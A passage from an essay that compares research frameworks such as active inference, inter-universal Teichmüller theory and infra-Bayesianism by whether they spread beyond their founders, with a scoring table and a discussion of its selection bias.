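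A large community does not show that the theory is right. Psychoanalysis had institutes, training programmes and many practitioners for decades while scientists disputed its central claims. Courses also attract people who already find a theory appealing. Active inference faces a more specific objection, that it can describe almost any behaviour. If someone leaves a party at ten, a modeller can suppose they strongly expected to be in bed by eleven. If they stay until three, the modeller can suppose a different expectation. Friston accepts this for the general principle behind it, which he has compared to the principle of least action in physics. Experiments cannot refute such a principle by itself, but they can refute a particular model built on it. Critics reply that a principle compatible with everything gives no reason to prefer these models to rival ones.

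The objection bears on whether people should adopt active inference, which is a separate question from whether the framework depends on its founder. The evidence is fairly clear that it doesn't. If Friston retired tomorrow, the textbook, the library, the company and the institute would remain, and people who had never worked with him would go on publishing.

### Inter-universal Teichmüller theory

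In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, posted four long papers setting out a theory he had built largely alone. He said it proved the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers a and b with no common factor and their sum c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. There are exceptions, such as 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3 and their product is only 6. The conjecture says that, for any given power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases. Many other results in number theory would follow from it.

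Mochizuki was already a respected mathematician who had proved a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in the 1990s, so specialists tried hard to read his papers on the abc conjecture, but most failed. Three months after the papers appeared, the mathematician O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that nobody has a proof until other mathematicians are convinced, and that convincing them is the author's job. Readers may be kind enough to try, she wrote, but they owe the author nothing. The same rule applies to a framework, whose founders ask for even more of a reader's time.

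In 2018 two well-known mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, reported what they believed was a fatal flaw in the short derivation of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal published by his own institute, RIMS, accepted the papers, but most specialists still consider the conjecture open, according to *Eine neue Geometrie*, a report from Kyoto in the German science magazine Spektrum. It describes two mathematicians at RIMS working on the theory in isolation while most of the field ignores them. Mochizuki names three collaborators in his latest report.

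Mochizuki has explained his theory in survey papers, slides, videos and a series of lectures that he makes available to professional mathematicians on request. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he worked through what he regards as his critics' mathematical misunderstandings. Some of these concern whether the theory needs its unusual set-up. He argues that the set-up avoids contradictions in set theory, an argument that one reader called "a complete non-starter" in a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*.

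In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) gives his view of why explanation has failed. Mathematicians won't study the four papers seriously until they have some confidence that the theory is correct, so they ask for a clear summary. He answers that they can understand the logic properly only by studying the papers. When he adds that the logic is simple, they feel insulted or refuse to believe that so much could follow from so little. One of Demski's readers described the first half of this circle for infra-Bayesianism.

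Mochizuki now hopes to break the circle with the proof-checking language Lean. He wants a record of the argument that nobody can misread, and has little interest in having a machine confirm a result he doesn't doubt. His plan has five stages, and in April 2026 his group was early in the first, which covers the disputed step. He reported that a bare outline of the last portion of this step had succeeded with mathematicians who knew Lean well and his theory only slightly. But the code was not ready for release, and he wrote that it worked only for people who already understood the basic set-up. He expects that his group will have to write the outlines for the first two stages. Other people could do most of the remaining three, which nobody disputes.

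A second attempt, Project LANA, is more independent of him. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) introduced it in March, with five core members and about seven junior ones. Two of the five, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led an earlier project that used Lean to check a difficult theorem of Scholze's. Another, Yuichiro Hoshi, works at RIMS and is helping with Mochizuki's own Lean code. By March, the members had spent more than a year on the theory in workshops and retreats in four countries.

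Their interim findings appeared in July in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. The original papers do not clearly explain, for instance, why two calculations of the same quantity are "tautologically equivalent". The project suspended judgement on whether there is a real gap or its members do not yet understand the theory deeply enough. This is more than earlier efforts produced, since the dispute now has a precise location and a group without a fixed position is working on it. But a team of about a dozen, including a colleague of the founder's, could not settle a step that the founder calls simple.

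Writing Lean code is no longer the main obstacle to checking a long proof. In August 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians have accepted since the 1990s. Claude finished in eleven days, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. It could draw on earlier Lean projects and on a literature in which many mathematicians had explained and checked the proof. No such literature exists for the disputed step, and a program can't formalise an argument that nobody can state in full.

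Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto who finds many of Mochizuki's concepts helpful, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028. He wants it to bring together specialists in the wider subject, including approaches that avoid Mochizuki's contested theory. If that works, the subject will gain researchers even if Mochizuki's framework does not, much as in the life-science subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied.

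Infra-Bayesianism is better off than Mochizuki's theory in one respect, because its critics question whether its published theorems are useful, not whether the proofs are correct. Checking the proofs in Lean would not resolve those doubts.

### The cases side by side

The scores below run from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), as of October 2026. A theory scores 2 for its textbook if a stranger could learn it from a book, and 1 if there are only surveys, lectures or introductions online. It scores 2 for its problems if outsiders can tell, without asking the founder, when they have solved one. A stable post means a long-term job that lets someone work on the theory.

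| Theory | Textbook | Stated problems | Stable posts | Link to experiments | Active recruiting | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagrams | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Active inference | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singular learning theory | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Computational mechanics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inter-universal Teichmüller theory | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
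| Infra-Bayesianism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Natural latents | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cartesian frames | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finite factored sets | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Another person could reasonably change many of these scores by a point. For example, Garrabrant had a long-term job at MIRI until 2024, so his two frameworks would have scored higher on posts while he was inventing them. Causal influence diagrams score 1 for outside contributors because most people who extended them joined the founders' group first. They would score 2 if the doctoral students and their supervisors counted as outside contributors.

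Frameworks with the same score can also differ greatly. Infra-Bayesianism and inter-universal Teichmüller theory both score 1 for outside contributors, but the score represents a handful of forum posts and a workshop paper for infra-Bayesianism, and a few mathematicians with close ties to Kyoto for inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. The table includes the first five because people took them up, and inter-universal Teichmüller theory because people mostly didn't, despite its founder's reputation. Every successful case involves a stable post, but the table is missing professors' theories that nobody took up, because they leave little trace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that professors propose 1,000 theories, of which 5% spread, and people without stable posts propose 100, of which 2% spread. Then 50 of the 52 successful theories, or 96%,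 would come from founders with stable posts, although a post raised a theory's chance of spreading only from 2% to 5%.

Some of the factors in the columns may be results of a theory's success as well as causes. VERSES hired people to work on active inference because the theory was already attracting attention, and publishers seldom commission a textbook for a subject without readers. Inter-universal Teichmüller theory is the only row where the founder had a secure post and the theory still didn't spread, and one such case is too few to separate cause from effect.

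Age matters too, since AIXI is 26 years old and infra-Bayesianism is six. In 2006, six years after Hutter's first paper, AIXI had one very dense book and a few researchers around its founder, so a table drawn up then might have ranked it only slightly above where infra-Bayesianism is now.
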